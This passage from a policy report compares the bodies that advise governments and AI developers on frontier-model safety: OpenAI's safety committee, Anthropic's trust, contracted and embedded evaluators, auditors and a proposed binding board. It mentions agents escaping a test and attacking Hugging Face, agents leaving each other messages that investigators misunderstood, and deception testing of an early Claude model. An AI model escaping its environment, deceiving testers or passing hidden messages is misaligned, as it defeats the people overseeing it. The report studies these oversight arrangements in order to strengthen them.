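Some people advise several of these bodies. Hadfield advises both California and Canada. Bengio sits on Canada's council, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both are well qualified, but if an official finds the same concern in three places, all three may reflect one person's judgement. The UN panel's consensus rule provides some protection against this, because its other members must also be broadly persuaded.

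### The forms compared

Among these advisers, only in-house testers regularly work with unreleased models. The EU panel is the only outside body whose questions can be put to a developer under threat of a fine.

| Body | Who sits on it | What they may see | Must anyone respond? | Who can dismiss or replace them | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff and officials | Unreleased models, if developers agree | No | The government | No fixed end, but no statute protects it |
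| US CAISSI | Technical staff, with an acting director | Models that developers agree to share | No | The administration | Depends on funding and the administration |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts independent of AI providers | What the AI Office shares or requests for them | Developers must answer the AI Office; the Commission may act on alerts | The Commission, which appoints them | Two-year terms under a standing law |
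| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 contributors, mostly researchers | Mainly published research | No | The governments that support it | No permanent mandate |
| UN scientific panel | 40 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society | Existing research | No | The General Assembly, which appoints them | Three-year terms, to February 2029 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, with some outside participants | Government intelligence and what companies report | No, but members can use their agencies' powers | The president | 120 days |
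| California's advisers | Four specialists in policy, oversight and technology | What the state and companies share | No | The governor | Until the recommendations are finished, unless the governor extends it |
| Canada's council | 13 scientists, investors, executives and former officials | What the government and companies share | No; ministers decide | The prime minister | No announced end date |

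## What forms does outside advice to developers take?

A company's board can stop it from releasing a model, which none of the bodies that advise governments can do on their own. The outsiders with the most direct influence on a release are therefore those who sit on a developer's board or choose its members.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI named four members when it made the committee independent in 2024, the same year Sam Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

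Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded an alignment research centre and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. Kolter has published research on breaking models' safeguards, so the committee has at least two practitioners. Christiano keeps his government post but will stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government's small testing centre has lost some of his expertise to the committee.

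OpenAI's leaders brief the company's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware protected this power when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. Directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

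The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little trouble. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened. Kolter earlier declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

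Not For Private Gain is mainly worried about the members' capacity. They work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they probably depend on briefings from the people they oversee. The public doesn't know whether anyone told them about the escaping agents before the attack on Hugging Face. The directors also have divided loyalties, since all except Kolter sat on both the company's board and the nonprofit's. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano seems to be that director, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

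In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could help with this by publishing what it delayed and why, at least after the model in question goes on sale.

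### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust advise the company's leaders on major decisions about risk, but they have no direct power over releases. The trust has five seats and elects and removes four of the company's seven directors. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade those directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with people who would, which is a slow process when a release is a week away.

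The trustees in October 2026, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them, were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

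The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four members is known for building or testing frontier models, so they count as civilians here. Stubbs comes closest to the technical work. He uses AI every day in his research, and as a member of JASON he has practice questioning technical briefings from a sponsor.

The Trust used to have more technical knowledge. Its first trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the Trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, although people who mainly choose directors may not need to understand training runs.

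Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This makes them more independent than most company directors, though money can influence people in other ways. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to be agreeable. Barring trustees from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave the Trust would remove that reason.

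The only uses of the Trust's power that Anthropic has publicised are appointments to the board, including Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In early October the Trust's directors were Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Three other directors represented ordinary shareholders and investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trustees filled the empty seat.

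Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that must show regulators its products are safe before selling them. But neither man has worked on frontier models, so they need others to tell them whether a test was any good.

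It is also unclear how far the Trust could oppose the company's founders. In 2023 Anthropic said that large enough majorities of its shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public. After the share sale, the seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, though they won't vote on the Trust's directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than it protects the public from a mistake by the founders and employees.

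### Testing under contract

Directors usually learn about a model from tests that other people run. The company's staff run most of them, but developers also invite independent evaluators such as METR. A typical evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access to a nearly finished model a few weeks before its release. It may also see the model's written reasoning and get answers about how the company trained it. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under all of these terms. It took no payment, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

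An outside evaluator can't delay a release, but the developer may act on its advice. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version after further training and published Apollo's advice. It deserves credit for that, but it also decided for itself whether it had fixed the problem.

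Limits on access can matter a great deal when the evaluator is looking for something rare. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator with time for 500 runs has this chance of seeing it happen at least once:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. A developer could therefore get a clean report on the same model by shortening the testing period, without asking the evaluator to change it.

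The Associated Press points out that the largest AI companies can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may fear not being invited back. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits the company to working with outside testers. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain notes that California can penalise OpenAI for violating the second framework, which contains the weaker commitment.

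### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match that commitment. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as keeping Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators but making the rest of Amodei's plan, which would slow AI development, depend on the whole industry.

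Neither company appears to have announced who the evaluators will be, what they will be allowed to see or whom they will report to. California may require something similar, and Newsroom America reports that the state's verifiers would assess the companies' evaluations and safety frameworks.

An outside adviser who worked at the developer every day would mainly add operational knowledge. The investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack misunderstood an important word in the agents' messages until their last visit, but someone who had worked there since May might have known what it meant. That person could also have asked the on-call staff on 27 June why they were letting the test continue. Over time, the adviser would learn which evaluations the engineers distrust.

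The same closeness can make an evaluator less willing to criticise. Bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest American banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision after the financial crisis and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him that this capture had set in within three weeks. An evaluator who eats lunch with a developer's engineers may come to share their view of which problems are normal, and may also hope to get a job there.

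Nuclear regulators offer a partial remedy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at commercial power plants since the late 1970s, and has limited how long they may stay at one site. The inspectors work for the regulator, which can order a plant to shut down. AI companies could easily rotate evaluators in the same way. Letting evaluators report a danger to a government without the company's approval would be harder, but an evaluator who can't do that might know more than any other outsider and still be unable to warn anyone.

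### Auditors

Testers find out what a model does, while auditors check whether the company did what it said it would do, such as keeping agents off the internet during a test or telling the board about an alarm. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. It is also unclear what would qualify a firm to be the auditor.

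Some states have gone further than voluntary promises. Illinois has taken up outside audits in SB 315. In California, Governor Newsom has ordered a state agency to speed up its work on SB 813 and AB 1405. As debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, after considering each body's staff qualifications and independence from the industry. The idea resembles one that Gillian Hadfield, now one of the governor's advisers, published in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would identify auditors without showing whether they could tell a sound containment test from a bad one.

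Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have experience of both AI and auditing, because assessing AI risk is so new. An accountant can check that a company followed its written procedure, but it takes an AI practitioner to notice that the procedure would miss AI agents leaving each other messages. An audit team probably needs both, and it might also recruit from industries such as aviation that have audited dangerous technology for decades.

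Who hires an auditor may matter as much as the auditor's skill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor who wanted to please an AI developer would have even more room to do so. A government could set up a similar central fund for AI audits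 without waiting for evaluation methods to improve.

### A board with binding powers

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposal for a single government-run AI project would give outside experts more power than any of these arrangements does. Congress would create a "civilian-led" board, meaning one outside military control. Its members would be technical experts, so most would count as practitioners in this report.

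They would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site. Before the project trained a model at a new scale, used it internally or gave it more permissions, its engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The board could refuse permission. It would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can separate the two completely.

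She takes the idea partly from a failed arrangement in 1945, when four physicists advised the civilian committee that advised the president on atomic energy. They weren't full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants, has more power. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The energy department must let the board in and answer its recommendations, but may still reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closest to what she wants, because its five commissioners can make binding rules.

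She would require more than a simple majority for decisions that might be irreversible. Suppose, for example, that a board has five members who decide independently, each with a 40 per cent chance of accepting a flawed safety case and an 80 per cent chance of accepting a sound one.

| Votes needed | Flawed case passes | Sound case passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 32% | 94% |
| Four of five | 9% | 74% |

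The stricter rule stops most of the flawed cases that a simple majority would let through, but it also delays about a quarter of the sound ones. That is probably a good trade for an irreversible decision. The rule works much less well if the members make the same mistakes, as they might if they all trained in the same few laboratories.

Choosing the members would be the hardest part. The law that created the nuclear safety board could require "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" because people broadly agreed on who they were. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that expertise in AI, and especially in its large-scale risks, is far less well established. She warns against treating machine learning publications as proof of such expertise, and cites informal polling at a leading AI conference in which many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". She would assess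 candidates on their understanding of catastrophic risk, and suggests looking for them at the government's testing centre, METR, Redwood Research and the military's testing organisations.

Those are sensible places to find people who can judge a safety case. But many people who choose to work at METR or Redwood already think AI is very dangerous, so a board drawn mainly from their staff could be as one-sided as Team B. The military testers would provide some balance, as would a few engineers who know frontier models well and doubt that they are dangerous.
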